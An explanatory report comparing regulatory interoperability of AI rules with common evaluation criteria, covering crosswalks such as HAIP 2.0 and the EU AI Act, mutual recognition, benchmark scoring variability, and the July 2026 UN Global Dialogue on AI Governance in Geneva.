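# Interoperable AI rules and common evaluation criteria: why governments find the second harder to agree

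## Two ways to align AI rules across borders

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) country by country, but the companies that build AI models sell them in many countries. The rules differ in kind as well as in detail. The European Union (EU) has a binding law, the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses. Britain leaves regulation mostly to its existing regulators, who apply five broad principles to their own industries, as Faveri, Shank and colleagues describe in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025). In the United States, the main federal framework is voluntary, and states such as California and New York have passed their own laws.

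Governments can align their AI rules in two ways. They can keep their rules different but make them work together, which officials call interoperability, so that a company can reuse its paperwork. They can also adopt common evaluation criteria, agreeing on how to test an AI model and what counts as a pass, so that two governments can reach the same judgement about the same model.

Companies want either kind of alignment because every extra set of rules adds cost. Faveri and colleagues point out that small firms can least afford a different system for each legal environment. Regulators worry that firms will shop around for the most convenient rules, a risk that the Montreal research centre CEIMIA raises in its *Policy Brief*. They also worry that a patchwork of incompatible rules will weaken oversight, as the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, warned in *The Annual AI Governance Report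 2025*. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) acknowledge in their *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* that developing countries may have "special difficulties" in writing technical rules and checking products against them. Alignment could let those countries rely on tests that others have already run.

### What the terms cover

Interoperability began as an engineering term for the ability of separate digital systems to work together. It has no agreed meaning when applied to government, as Onikepe noted in *Interoperability in AI Governance* (2024). *Framework Interoperability* (Sabbah, 2024) lists forms as different as declarations, taxonomies and treaties.

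Regulatory interoperability is a narrower idea, in which countries keep their own AI rules but a company can use documents, evidence or approvals produced under one country's rules to satisfy another's. It appeals to Sabbah because it reduces friction at the border and still leaves governments some freedom to regulate as they like. The adjustment can be one-sided. For example, a country that wants the EU to treat its data protection as adequate has to adapt its framework to the EU's, while the EU changes nothing.

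Faveri and colleagues compare this kind of coherence to the standard shipping container. Countries have different rules about which side of the road lorries drive on, how fast they may go and what containers may hold, but goods still cross borders as long as no country insists on a container that other countries' ships and railways cannot carry. They grant that AI is less simple. An important difference is that anyone who measures a container with a tape measure gets the same length, while no comparable tool exists for measuring how dangerous an AI model is.

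Technical interoperability, the older, engineering sense of the term, means that AI systems and software can exchange data and work together through shared formats or protocols. These formats can also carry regulatory information. *Position* (2026), which argues for technical protocols alongside laws, proposes a machine-readable "nutrition label" that would travel with an AI system across borders and record its bias, energy use and data sources. Laws would still set the thresholds and provide enforcement. The proposal relies on "comparable metrics", but a common file format doesn't make metrics comparable, because two laboratories can fill in the same field with numbers that mean different things.

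An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or will do under pressure from a determined user. Countries have common evaluation criteria when they agree on what to test, how to test it and how to score it. In the fullest form, they also agree on what result is acceptable.

None of this amounts to full harmonisation, where every country has the same rule. Two countries could share a hacking test and a pass mark and still disagree about copyright, privacy and who pays when an AI system causes harm. But the word is sometimes used more narrowly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses "harmonization" for a form of common evaluation criteria, with a common minimum standard and a shared way of measuring it. Any company remains free to set itself a stricter limit.

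Trade law already treats these routes separately. Under the WTO agreement, members should base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, which pushes them towards the same rule. Under two other clauses, they should consider accepting other members' different regulations as equivalent, and should accept the results of other members' product checks whenever possible. Proposals for AI often combine several approaches. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation (CIC), puts a common framework for testing advanced models under one pillar of its plan for UN talks and interoperable rules under another. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for both compatible safety frameworks and shared methods.

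### Six steps of agreement

Governments have several options between no agreement and a single world rule. The table lists them from least to most demanding.

| Step | What the countries agree on | What each still decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | What terms such as "high-risk" mean | Every actual requirement |
| Matched paperwork | Which document under one framework answers which requirement under the other | The tests that the documents report |
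| Shared test methods | The tasks, prompts, tools, time and computing power | How to turn the model's answers into a number |
| Shared scoring | What counts as a success and how the points add up | How high a score is too high |
| Shared thresholds | The test result or level of risk at which a rule requires action | Which action |
| Shared consequences | The action itself, such as added safeguards or no release | The rest of its AI law |

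Regulatory interoperability requires countries to share only vocabulary and paperwork. The usual tool is a crosswalk, which matches the requirements of one framework to those of another and shows the gaps. Singapore and the United States have produced one. Common evaluation criteria require at least shared test methods and, in their fullest form, shared thresholds. Countries that also adopt the same consequences have harmonised that part of their law, whatever they call it. The table does not list technical interoperability separately because software can exchange files whether or not governments agree on anything.

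Even the modest first step is difficult. The Policy Network on AI, a group under the UN's Internet Governance Forum, observed in *AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024) that countries were starting to assign risk levels to AI systems in different ways. Singapore looked at the possible impact on people and society, while China started from the characteristics of the technology and its uses. A crosswalk can compare two such schemes, but the same system may fall in the top category of one and the middle of the other.

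The line between test methods and scoring may look fussy. It has a basis in how testers arrive at a number, which Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write as a chain of operations:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the set of questions, P is the prompt that presents them, and I is the run of the model m, including the limit on answer length. E extracts the answer from the model's text and marks it, and A combines the marks into one figure. D, P and I belong to the test method, while E and A belong to the scoring. Changing any of them can change the result even if the model stays the same.

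Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, on ten models. Two of the benchmarks contained pairs of closely similar tasks, which should have ranked the models in much the same order. But the rankings agreed only weakly, at 0.29 for one pair and 0.24 for the other, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The researchers attribute this largely to marking. Only one of the two marking conventions gave credit for partly correct answers, and the benchmarks also differed over whether to accept an alternative name for the right answer.

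Governments can also adopt a common threshold before they agree on how to test for it. Anterola and colleagues report that California and New York both define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Neither state prescribes a test for whether a model reaches that threshold, so each company makes its own estimate. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends the reverse order, in which countries begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and only gradually explore recognising each other's results.

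### An invented example: one model, two countries

In a hypothetical example, Country A gives a new model 100 hacking tasks, and the model scores 62%. A's law restricts the release of any model that scores 60% or more, so A restricts this one. Country B gives the model the same tasks with different prompts, and it scores 48%. B has no threshold, and the model goes on sale there.

A crosswalk would show the developer that A's "capability report" and B's "risk file" cover mostly the same information, such as a description of the model, its security measures and its test results. The developer could then write one dossier and send it to both governments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar approach for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Developers would assemble them from reusable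 modules, using the ones that a given jurisdiction requires. But the paper also notes that outsiders struggle to verify or reproduce the evidence in a safety case as long as evaluation methods aren't standardised.

The two regulators now hold the same dossier, with both scores in it, and they still do opposite things. The crosswalk has worked as intended, and even shows that nothing in B's rules corresponds to A's 60% line, but it cannot close that gap.

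Suppose B copies A's threshold. Both laws now restrict release at 60%, word for word, and the regulators still disagree, because B's own test puts the model at 48%. Identical rules have produced opposite verdicts. (B could also have written its threshold in another unit altogether. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to expected harm and OpenAI's to what the model can do, so that one model can cross OpenAI's line without crossing Google DeepMind's.)

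Agreeing on the prompts would help, but different scoring rules alone can produce the same gap. Suppose A and B use the same prompts, and the model completes 48 of the 100 tasks and gets halfway through another 28. B counts only completed tasks, so it gives the model 48%, while A gives half a point for each half-finished task and arrives at 48 + 14 = 62%.

To reach the same verdict on a model, countries must agree on the prompts, the scoring and the threshold. If A and B agree to award half points and set the threshold at 60%, the model exceeds it in both countries. Even with the same verdict, A may restrict the model's release while B asks for extra safeguards.

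Published evidence suggests that a 14-point gap is an ordinary disagreement between two competent laboratories. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, changing the prompting method shifted the scores of all ten models, by 7 points for the median model and 40 for the most sensitive one. One model lost 85.9 points because a benchmark's software cut off each answer at the first line break, but that result is less relevant because a careful tester would catch the fault. Four of the eight benchmarks also consist almost wholly of knowledge questions, so the audit's figures apply only roughly to practical hacking tests. Results on practical tests vary for other reasons too, including how much computing power the tester allows, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

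### Mutual recognition

Countries can also avoid repeating each other's work through mutual recognition, where one accepts another's test results or certificates. The idea is much older than AI regulation. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), an OECD working paper, classifies mutual recognition by what countries recognise. In the most ambitious form, they recognise each other's rules, so a product that is lawful in one country may enter the other. The paper finds only two examples, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and both rest on unusually deep economic integration.

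The common version covers only testing, and the paper counts more than 130 such agreements. In a traditional agreement, the two countries keep their different rules. A laboratory in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's rules, and the importing country trusts the laboratory to test it properly. In what the EU calls an "enhanced" agreement, the countries align their rules first. Under the WTO agreement, a member can also accept results from a procedure different from its own if it is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance.

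In the invented example, these arrangements differ in what A must trust B to do. B's laboratory could run A's test, with A's prompts and scoring, and A could accept the resulting 62% without repeating the work. A would have to trust B's testers, but the two countries would not need common criteria, and B could still reach its own judgement of the model. If A accepted B's own test instead, it would have a score of 48% that it could not compare with its 60% threshold, and B has no verdict for A to adopt. A would have to believe that B's whole process, including its prompts, protects the public as well as A's does. If the two countries used identical tests, a result from either laboratory would serve both, and A would need to trust only that B had run the test competently and reported the result honestly.

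Under *Article 39* of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of the EU's own approved assessors if they meet the same requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The law's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its page about the article, links this to the EU's WTO commitments. The foreign body would check AI systems against EU rules, so a company would avoid a second assessment without any change to the EU's criteria.

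This kind of trust is hard to build even for familiar products. The EU and the United States concluded a recognition agreement for six sectors in 1998. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that by 2016 it worked in two of them and covered a fifth of the trade its backers had expected. The parts on medicines, medical devices and electrical goods did not function. They add that most of the cost of technical trade barriers comes from differences between the rules rather than from duplicate testing, and a traditional recognition agreement does not remove those differences.

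## Mapping one country's AI framework onto another's

Matching paperwork takes less trust than accepting another country's test results, and governments have made more progress on it. They have worked mainly through the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 group of rich democracies started under Japan's presidency in May 2023. That October, the G7 leaders issued a code of conduct with 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by an advocacy group that takes part in the process, lists actions ranging from identifying risks and securing models to tracing the origin of content and using AI on global problems. Under the code, developers should test their models, but it doesn't specify which tests to use or what result counts as a pass.

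At their 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the G7 leaders pledged to make their approaches to AI governance more interoperable, while accepting that their policies would continue to differ. Their ministers had already asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, for a way to monitor whether companies apply the G7's AI code of conduct. The OECD tested a questionnaire on 20 organisations in ten countries and opened it to everyone in February 2025. Companies describe their own practices, and the OECD publishes their answers as reports, of which there were 25 in 2025.

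The current version, HAIP 2.0, dates from May 2026. Its questions fall under seven themes, which the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* lists: risk identification and evaluation, risk management and information security, transparency reporting, organisational governance and incident management, content authentication and provenance, research and investment, and human and global interests. Several questions now pair tick-boxes with a written description, so readers can count how many companies report a practice and see how each carries it out. The OECD (2026) also announced that companies could concentrate on the questions that fit their role, whether they build models, build applications or only use them.

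In March 2026 the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) counted 66 countries and regions as members, with 38 companies and other organisations in a parallel partners' community. Members support the "spirit" of the process, and any projects are voluntary. Thirty-four members attended that month's meeting in Tokyo, according to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026).

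Participation by companies is more limited. By the launch of HAIP 2.0, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete a report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The OECD received 31 reports from June to September. The entry requirements are modest enough that Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, filed one of the first reports in 2025, alongside Google and OpenAI.

### A crosswalk between the EU's rules and HAIP 2.0

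The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to EU AI Act Mapping* (2025) is a typical crosswalk. The alliance, an industry body, compared each of its own AI controls (single concrete measures, such as keeping a log) with specific articles, recitals and annexes of the AI Act, graded the coverage as full, partial or absent, and gave its reasons.

The French centre CeSIA did a similar exercise for HAIP 2.0 in June 2026, comparing the questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly. This means about 46% of all the questions have at least a partial match, about 34% share little more than a subject with an EU requirement, and 20% have no counterpart.

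The table compares the two sides on three subjects. CeSIA graded individual questions, so its verdict on a particular question may differ.

| Subject | EU rules | HAIP 2.0 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for risk | Assign four named responsibilities and give them resources | Describe how the organisation governs AI risk | Good, if the company starts from its EU documents |
| Serious incidents | Report each one to the EU's AI Office | Describe how the organisation manages incidents | Partial |
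| AI for global problems | No duty | Describe what the organisation does | None |

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out the four responsibilities in the first row: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A developer that signs the code must describe in its safety framework who holds each responsibility, and must give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The developer can reuse that description in its HAIP report with little editing.

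The reverse is less certain, because a company may truthfully tell the OECD that a committee of senior managers oversees AI risk and still have nobody in charge of assurance. The meaning of the EU commitment isn't entirely settled either. The Commission published a report on how to interpret it, and concentrated on the four responsibilities because they needed clarification most.

The two texts both cover incidents but call for different documents. Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, obliges developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A HAIP report describes the company's general procedure, and the OECD invites companies to update it once a year. A company can use one good procedure for both, but a published description of it can't replace a notice about a specific incident,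 and a company is unlikely to want to publish everything in that notice. For high-risk AI systems, which a separate article covers, the European Commission has said that it seeks alignment with the OECD's common framework for reporting incidents, which could make the notices themselves more similar.

The third row has no match because the two frameworks have different purposes. The G7 wanted companies to apply advanced AI to problems such as climate change and disease as well as to control its risks. The AI Act regulates the models and systems that companies put on the market, but doesn't require anyone to use them for such problems. A company's EU file therefore contains nothing it could reuse for this row.

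Ségerie and Salter call the overlap good news for companies that already comply with EU law, because they can draw on their EU evidence to file a HAIP report. The crosswalk reduces the work of preparing this voluntary report but leaves the compulsory EU work roughly unchanged, since nothing in the AI Act lets a developer submit a HAIP report in place of its EU documents. A company outside the EU that has already filed a HAIP report will have some of the material it needs if it later enters the European market, but it will still have to find out which parts the EU considers sufficient.

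### One word, several requirements

Figures like CeSIA's depend on how much detail the analyst compares. If the analyst compares only headings, nearly every AI framework matches every other, because nearly all have headings for transparency and accountability.

Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys told a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that the company had tried to build an AI model to match different rules automatically, and had expected the job to be easy. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Ahmed said that an AI model readily produces a high-level mapping, but the details don't correspond one to one. For example, Ahmed said, transparency in an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard means that a company can explain its model, while in the EU Act it means that the company can produce evidence, such as system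 logs.

Two hypothetical banks use AI to decide on loans. The first can tell every rejected applicant which factors counted against them, but deletes the system's records each night. The second keeps all of its system's records, but nobody can explain the system's decisions. Under Ahmed's definitions, the first bank meets the ISO requirement and fails the EU one, while the second does the opposite. A crosswalk that matched "transparency" with "transparency" would suggest that each bank had met both requirements.

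Ahmed's account simplifies the Act, which covers logs in one article, instructions for businesses that use a high-risk system in another, and telling people that they are talking to a machine in a third. A single term in one framework may therefore correspond to parts of several articles in the other, which makes matching even harder. Ahmed recommended matching individual controls two or three levels down, and urged the meeting to invest in a common reference model of those controls so that companies don't each have to build their own. Infosys has no obvious reason to disparage the Hiroshima process, since it had pledged to file a HAIP report and had co-hosted an event about the framework in February, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* shows.

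Even careful manual mapping can contain errors. *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method* (Fabiano, 2026) maps the links among 14 legal instruments surrounding the AI Act. Fabiano described each link from the viewpoint of one instrument, then reconstructed it from the other's and checked it against both texts. The second reading exposed six wrong article references, three inaccurate descriptions of the legal relationship, and one link that two published descriptions presented differently.

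Some of the distinctions are subtle. Under the AI Act, for example, a cybersecurity certificate can support a presumption that a system complies, but only within limits, and other EU product laws use the same certification scheme differently. An analyst who recorded only that the two laws "refer to" each other would miss this. Fabiano mapped a single regulatory environment, and a crosswalk between countries with different legal traditions is unlikely to be easier.

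### From Singapore's toolkit to ASEAN's guide

Governments were making crosswalks, which link items in one framework to items in another, before HAIP had a questionnaire. In October 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework and software toolkit. NIST's framework is a general guide to managing risk and groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. AI Verify combines technical tests, for example of fairness and robustness, with checks on a company's procedures. A company that had worked through AI Verify could use the crosswalk to see how much of the American framework it had covered.

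Both frameworks were voluntary, and the OECD's *From dialogue to delivery* still groups AI Verify with Singapore's voluntary guidance and assurance tools. The crosswalk also didn't have to reconcile two pass marks, because NIST's framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. An AI Verify fairness score could help an American customer form a view of a system, but it couldn't show that the system had passed an American test, because no such test existed.

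Japan is now leading a similar effort with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026), ministers undertook to map the Hiroshima code onto ASEAN's guide for generative AI, and Singapore agreed to co-lead the work. The guide (ASEAN, 2025) expands an earlier one and makes recommendations on accountability, data, incident reporting, and testing and assurance, among other subjects. The Hiroshima code covers many of the same subjects.

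Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, reported in Geneva that the two sides had found some gaps and many more common points, and that social or cultural differences explained many of the gaps. Iida thought that other pairs of countries or regions could do the same. The report is encouraging but hard to assess, because Iida gave no figures and was describing a project that Japan leads. Two voluntary texts written in general terms would probably overlap on most points anyway.

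Cultural differences also matter less in a crosswalk than in a shared test. A crosswalk can list an item as "differs for cultural reasons" and leave the difference unresolved, but two laboratories running a shared test have to decide whether the same chatbot answer is offensive or harmless. The January statement reflects this to some extent. The ministers promised to deepen their collaboration on benchmarks and evaluation methods, but they named no common test they intended to adopt.

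### Protocols that spread without a treaty

Technical interoperability has advanced much faster, with little government involvement. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open format for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Before that, developers often wrote a separate connector for each pairing, so 10 applications and 20 databases could require 200 connectors. With a common protocol, each application and database needs only one, for a total of 30.

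The protocol has each tool describe itself in the same way. A program that offers access to a calendar, for example, lists the available actions, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each. The AI application reads the list and sends its requests in the matching format. OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, announced support within five months. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, which looks after many shared software projects.

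Companies had good reasons to join, since each gained access to tools that others had built and none had to give up a product or accept someone else's judgement of its model. Mistakes are also easy to notice because a connection that doesn't follow the format usually fails at once, whereas two regulators can use the word "transparency" differently for years before anyone loses money as a result.

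*Position*, which proposes a machine-readable "nutrition label" for AI systems, argues that regulatory information could spread in a similar way. One of its precedents is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. This became a common security requirement without a treaty, after a US executive order and government purchasing rules made suppliers provide it. If large public buyers demanded an AI label, sellers everywhere would have a reason to produce one. Goh (2026) reported in *Singapore taking first steps on ‘nutrition label’ for AI apps* that Singapore is instead trying a voluntary label for AI apps and involving its ASEAN neighbours.

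This is a good argument for a common format, but it doesn't show that the contents would be comparable. Two competent engineers who list the components of the same program should produce nearly the same list, but if they measure its fairness, they may get different results even if neither makes a mistake. *Position* would require every label to report at least one overall fairness measure and one for subgroups, but would leave some choice over which measures to use.

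Two accurate measurements of the same AI system can give opposite impressions of its fairness. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, that 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, and that an AI system selects exactly those 90 people. One common measure, equalised odds, compares the system's error rates for the two groups. The system made no errors, so its result is perfect. Another, disparate impact, compares the groups' selection rates. The system selected 30% of the women and 60% of the men, a ratio of 0.5, which is well below the 0.8 that American regulators have traditionally treated as a warning sign.

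*Position* acknowledges that no definition of fairness is universally correct, and recommends that companies document their choice of measure and its limitations. This documentation helps an expert who reads the label, but does little to help a regulator's software compare two labels that use different measures.

Energy use is more promising. The paper calls for a standard setting, with a specified task, hardware and method of measurement, so that figures from different companies would be comparable. But countries that accept such a setting have agreed on a test method, which is part of a set of common evaluation criteria. That agreement would make the label comparable, and the file format would only record the result.

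The paper's other main precedent, the information security standard ISO 27001, has a similar limit. It helped companies put the EU's data protection law into practice by turning broad duties into procedures that an auditor could check. *Position* itself points out that ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages security, whereas an AI label would have to describe how a product behaves. An AI model may behave differently given new prompts or different data, so a figure that was correct at certification can later be misleading.

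### What a crosswalk obliges anyone to do

A crosswalk by itself creates no legal duties. The governments that support the Hiroshima process don't have to change a law, accept a foreign document or let in a product that they would otherwise keep out. Reporting is voluntary, and companies write their own answers. The OECD (2026) promotes the reports as a source of "comparable information" on AI practices, and the tick-boxes make practices easier to compare, but not test results. In the earlier example of Countries A and B, a company could have used either version of the hacking test and accurately reported that it tests its models for dangerous capabilities.

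The G7 countries also gave up little when they wrote the code. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observed that the code builds on and "aligns closely with existing policies in all G7 nations". In 2025 CAIDP urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. The G7 has since reaffirmed the process, and the OECD has improved the questionnaire, but the code remains voluntary.

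The work still has some value. Once a company has described its safeguards in public, journalists and customers can hold it to that description. Officials can also use a crosswalk to see where their rules actually differ, which they need to know before they can negotiate the differences. And a government could make a voluntary document such as a HAIP report a condition of selling to the state, much as the United States did with the software bill of materials.

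Governments may have agreed easily because they think alike about AI risk, or because general, voluntary texts leave little to argue about. Iida's long list of common points fits both explanations equally well. The crosswalks so far can't show which is right, because none of them has required a government to accept a model that its own rules would have kept off the market.

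## The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026

The United Nations (UN) held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Unlike the G7, which wrote the Hiroshima code before inviting other countries to support it, the UN let every country speak before there was any text to sign. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil society project CADE.

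### What the General Assembly put on the agenda

UN members promised to create the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, adopted at a summit in September 2024. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, which also created an independent scientific panel of 40 experts. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as an informal place for governments, companies and researchers to compare practices without drafting a treaty. It adds that the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget.

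The United Nations lists seven themes from the resolution. Two are "the interoperability and compatibility of artificial intelligence governance approaches" and the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems. The other five are capacity gaps; the wider social and economic implications of AI; human rights; transparency and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models.

None of the seven themes includes a call for common evaluation. A government could raise it under the theme of safe systems, since showing that a system is safe requires some form of testing, but the theme's wording doesn't require governments to discuss tests or agree on them.

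The organisers sorted the seven themes into four clusters and put safe systems and interoperability in the same one. This blurred the difference between the two themes, even though two countries can have compatible paperwork for a model that neither has tested well.

### A proposal to keep the two apart

Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had suggested a different structure in January 2026, in which the Dialogue would produce a "roadmap" with six annexes. Annex I, under the heading of managing risks, would be a common framework for testing frontier models. National regulators would develop it with the scientific panel. Annex V, under the heading of aligning rules, would help different laws work together by setting a minimum for what companies document and disclose, helping match equivalent requirements, and offering templates for mutual recognition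 agreements.

The two annexes address different problems. Camelli and de Mooij want common testing because models advance faster than governments can oversee them, and many countries have no means of testing. They want interoperability because diverging rules raise costs and create uncertainty. They also expect the major powers to compete over whose rules become the baseline, and hope to reduce that risk by limiting the UN to a facilitating role and leaving each country in charge of its own law. They don't offer a similar reassurance about the testing framework, and it would be harder to give, because a country that adopts a common test gives up some of its say over what counts as dangerous.

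Even Annex I doesn't include a pass mark, meaning a level of risk at which governments would have to block a release. It does mention "disclosure thresholds", which would presumably determine when a company has to reveal something. It would take countries as far as shared test methods, and perhaps shared scoring, in the six steps described earlier.

The plan gave governments 24 months to agree on the structure at the first Dialogue, negotiate the annexes afterwards and send the result to the General Assembly. The Geneva meeting instead ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

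### The Secretary-General's call for common methods

When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres named interoperability between governance regimes as one of its goals, according to a Xinhua report in New Kerala. The UN transcript of the Geneva opening session, *Setting the Scene*, shows him going further and calling for "common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks". He argued that safety "travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems and measure risk, while a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs and protects no one.

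Guterres called for common evaluation criteria, which the resolution had left out. But he didn't say what the criteria should contain, who would write them or what should happen to a model that didn't meet them.

Guterres's most specific request for testing was a pledge by companies not to deploy any AI system that children can access unless it has undergone child-specific safety tests and is under independent oversight. He compared this to the way societies treat toys and medicines. A regulator decides what counts as proof that a medicine is safe, but the pledge, as he described it, doesn't specify a test or a required result, so two companies could both keep it while using tests of very different difficulty.

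### Adapters, aircraft and minimum viable interoperability

The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI took up most of the next morning. The United Nations publishes an automatic transcript, which is not an official record. A facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) opened by comparing AI rules to electrical systems. Countries have different plugs and voltages, but travellers can still charge their laptops because manufacturers have developed adapters and common standards. The facilitator called harmonisation "neither realistic nor entirely necessary".

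The comparison works well for paperwork but less well for tests, because countries share units for voltage and the length of a shipping container but have no shared unit for the danger of an AI model.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, co-led the session with Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit organisation. Bogantes told delegates that the world had enough AI principles and needed a common way to prove that companies and governments were applying them. She proposed a "minimal viable interoperability" with five parts, which countries should advance before the next Dialogue in 2027:

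- shared terminology
- comparable risk classifications
- consistent documentation
- interoperable incident reporting
- multilingual evaluation methods

In the meantime, countries would also work towards recognising each other's tests, audits and certificates. The first four items would make different rules easier to use together. Only the fifth is about how to test a model, and Bogantes set no common threshold.

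Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the plan and describes its parts as technical measures that are "not overtly political" and that countries can build even while geopolitical tension rises. This seems right for terminology and file formats, but doubtful for risk classifications. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) told the session that no two regulators currently mean the same thing by "high-risk AI". A government that makes its categories comparable with another's may have to explain why it allows something that the other government restricts.

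The UAE's adviser preferred "selective and deliberate compatibility" in the areas that matter most to most countries. She didn't want a single standard, because it could settle at the lowest common denominator and hold back innovation. Eugênio Garcia of Brazil likewise warned against confusing interoperability with uniformity, and said interoperability should not restrict a country's right to choose its own rules. He also called safe AI a political, social and developmental challenge as well as a technical one, which doesn't quite fit Chatham House's description. Japan and the Indian company Infosys spoke about the mapping work described in the previous section.

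Other speakers asked for more than compatible rules. Latvia's delegate put shared evaluation methods and open benchmarks first on a list of priorities. France's delegate wanted UN organisations to take a leading role in drafting common safety and security standards, and urged countries to cooperate on independent evaluation of models before release. Neither explained how countries should choose the tests or what result a model should have to achieve.

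The moderator asked Seema Malhotra, a British Foreign Office minister, which measurement standards and evaluation methods mattered most for a common foundation. Malhotra described the work of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is one of the most experienced testing institutes, and of the Network, the group of government AI institutes that Britain currently chairs. She didn't single out any standard for all governments to adopt.

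Leonardo Cervera Navas, a senior official at the European Data Protection Supervisor, made the strongest case for common rules. He said flying is dangerous but works extremely well because the same safety rules apply whether a passenger boards in Kabul or New York. He wanted countries to agree on some basic safety and ethical rules for AI and apply them everywhere.

Aviation shows that countries with very different politics can accept common safety rules. But an aircraft's safety doesn't depend on what language its passengers speak, whereas a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with the same request in Dari. Governments designing a common AI test therefore have to decide which languages and users it covers. Delegates from poorer countries spoke more about this than about any other subject.

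### Countries that cannot run the tests

Pakistan's delegate argued that a small number of states and companies set the benchmarks for trustworthy AI, often through national institutes in which most of the world has no say. The delegate said this would produce standards that are "exported rather than shared" and leave developing countries to accept safety assurances they cannot check. The delegate supported interoperability as a bridge between systems, but not as a way to make a few countries' rules binding on the rest.

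Suppose that Countries A and B from the earlier example, which each tested the same model, now agree on one test and one threshold. Country C has neither a testing laboratory nor enough computing power to run the test. A and B can check each other's results, but C can only accept their verdict. If the test omits C's main language, that verdict is also weak evidence of how the model will treat C's citizens. Under interoperable rules, C would have received a dossier and made its own decision, even if it couldn't verify the dossier's contents.

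Bogantes had given figures for this imbalance at the start of the session:

| Measure | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | About 75% | About 15% | About 10% |

Bogantes said the scientific panel had found that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. She argued that countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks testers measure, which benchmarks others accept and which languages the tests include.

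The practical barriers begin well before any testing. A researcher from the Centre for Responsible AI at an Indian Institute of Technology could not get a visa in time to attend, so a colleague read the statement and explained the researcher's absence.

A common test is expensive to run in many languages. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and AI developers train and evaluate their models in only a fraction of them. A safety test of 500 questions would grow to 3.5 million if testers ran it in every language, and fluent speakers would have to check at least a sample of the answers in each. Models often perform less safely in languages with little digital text, as Bogantes pointed out, so testers would find the most problems in the languages they are most likely to skip. Latvia's delegate, whose language has about 2 million speakers, said the gap between large and small languages in leading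 models was widening. Using AI in a small language also costs several times more, because the software splits the same text into more of the units that companies charge for.

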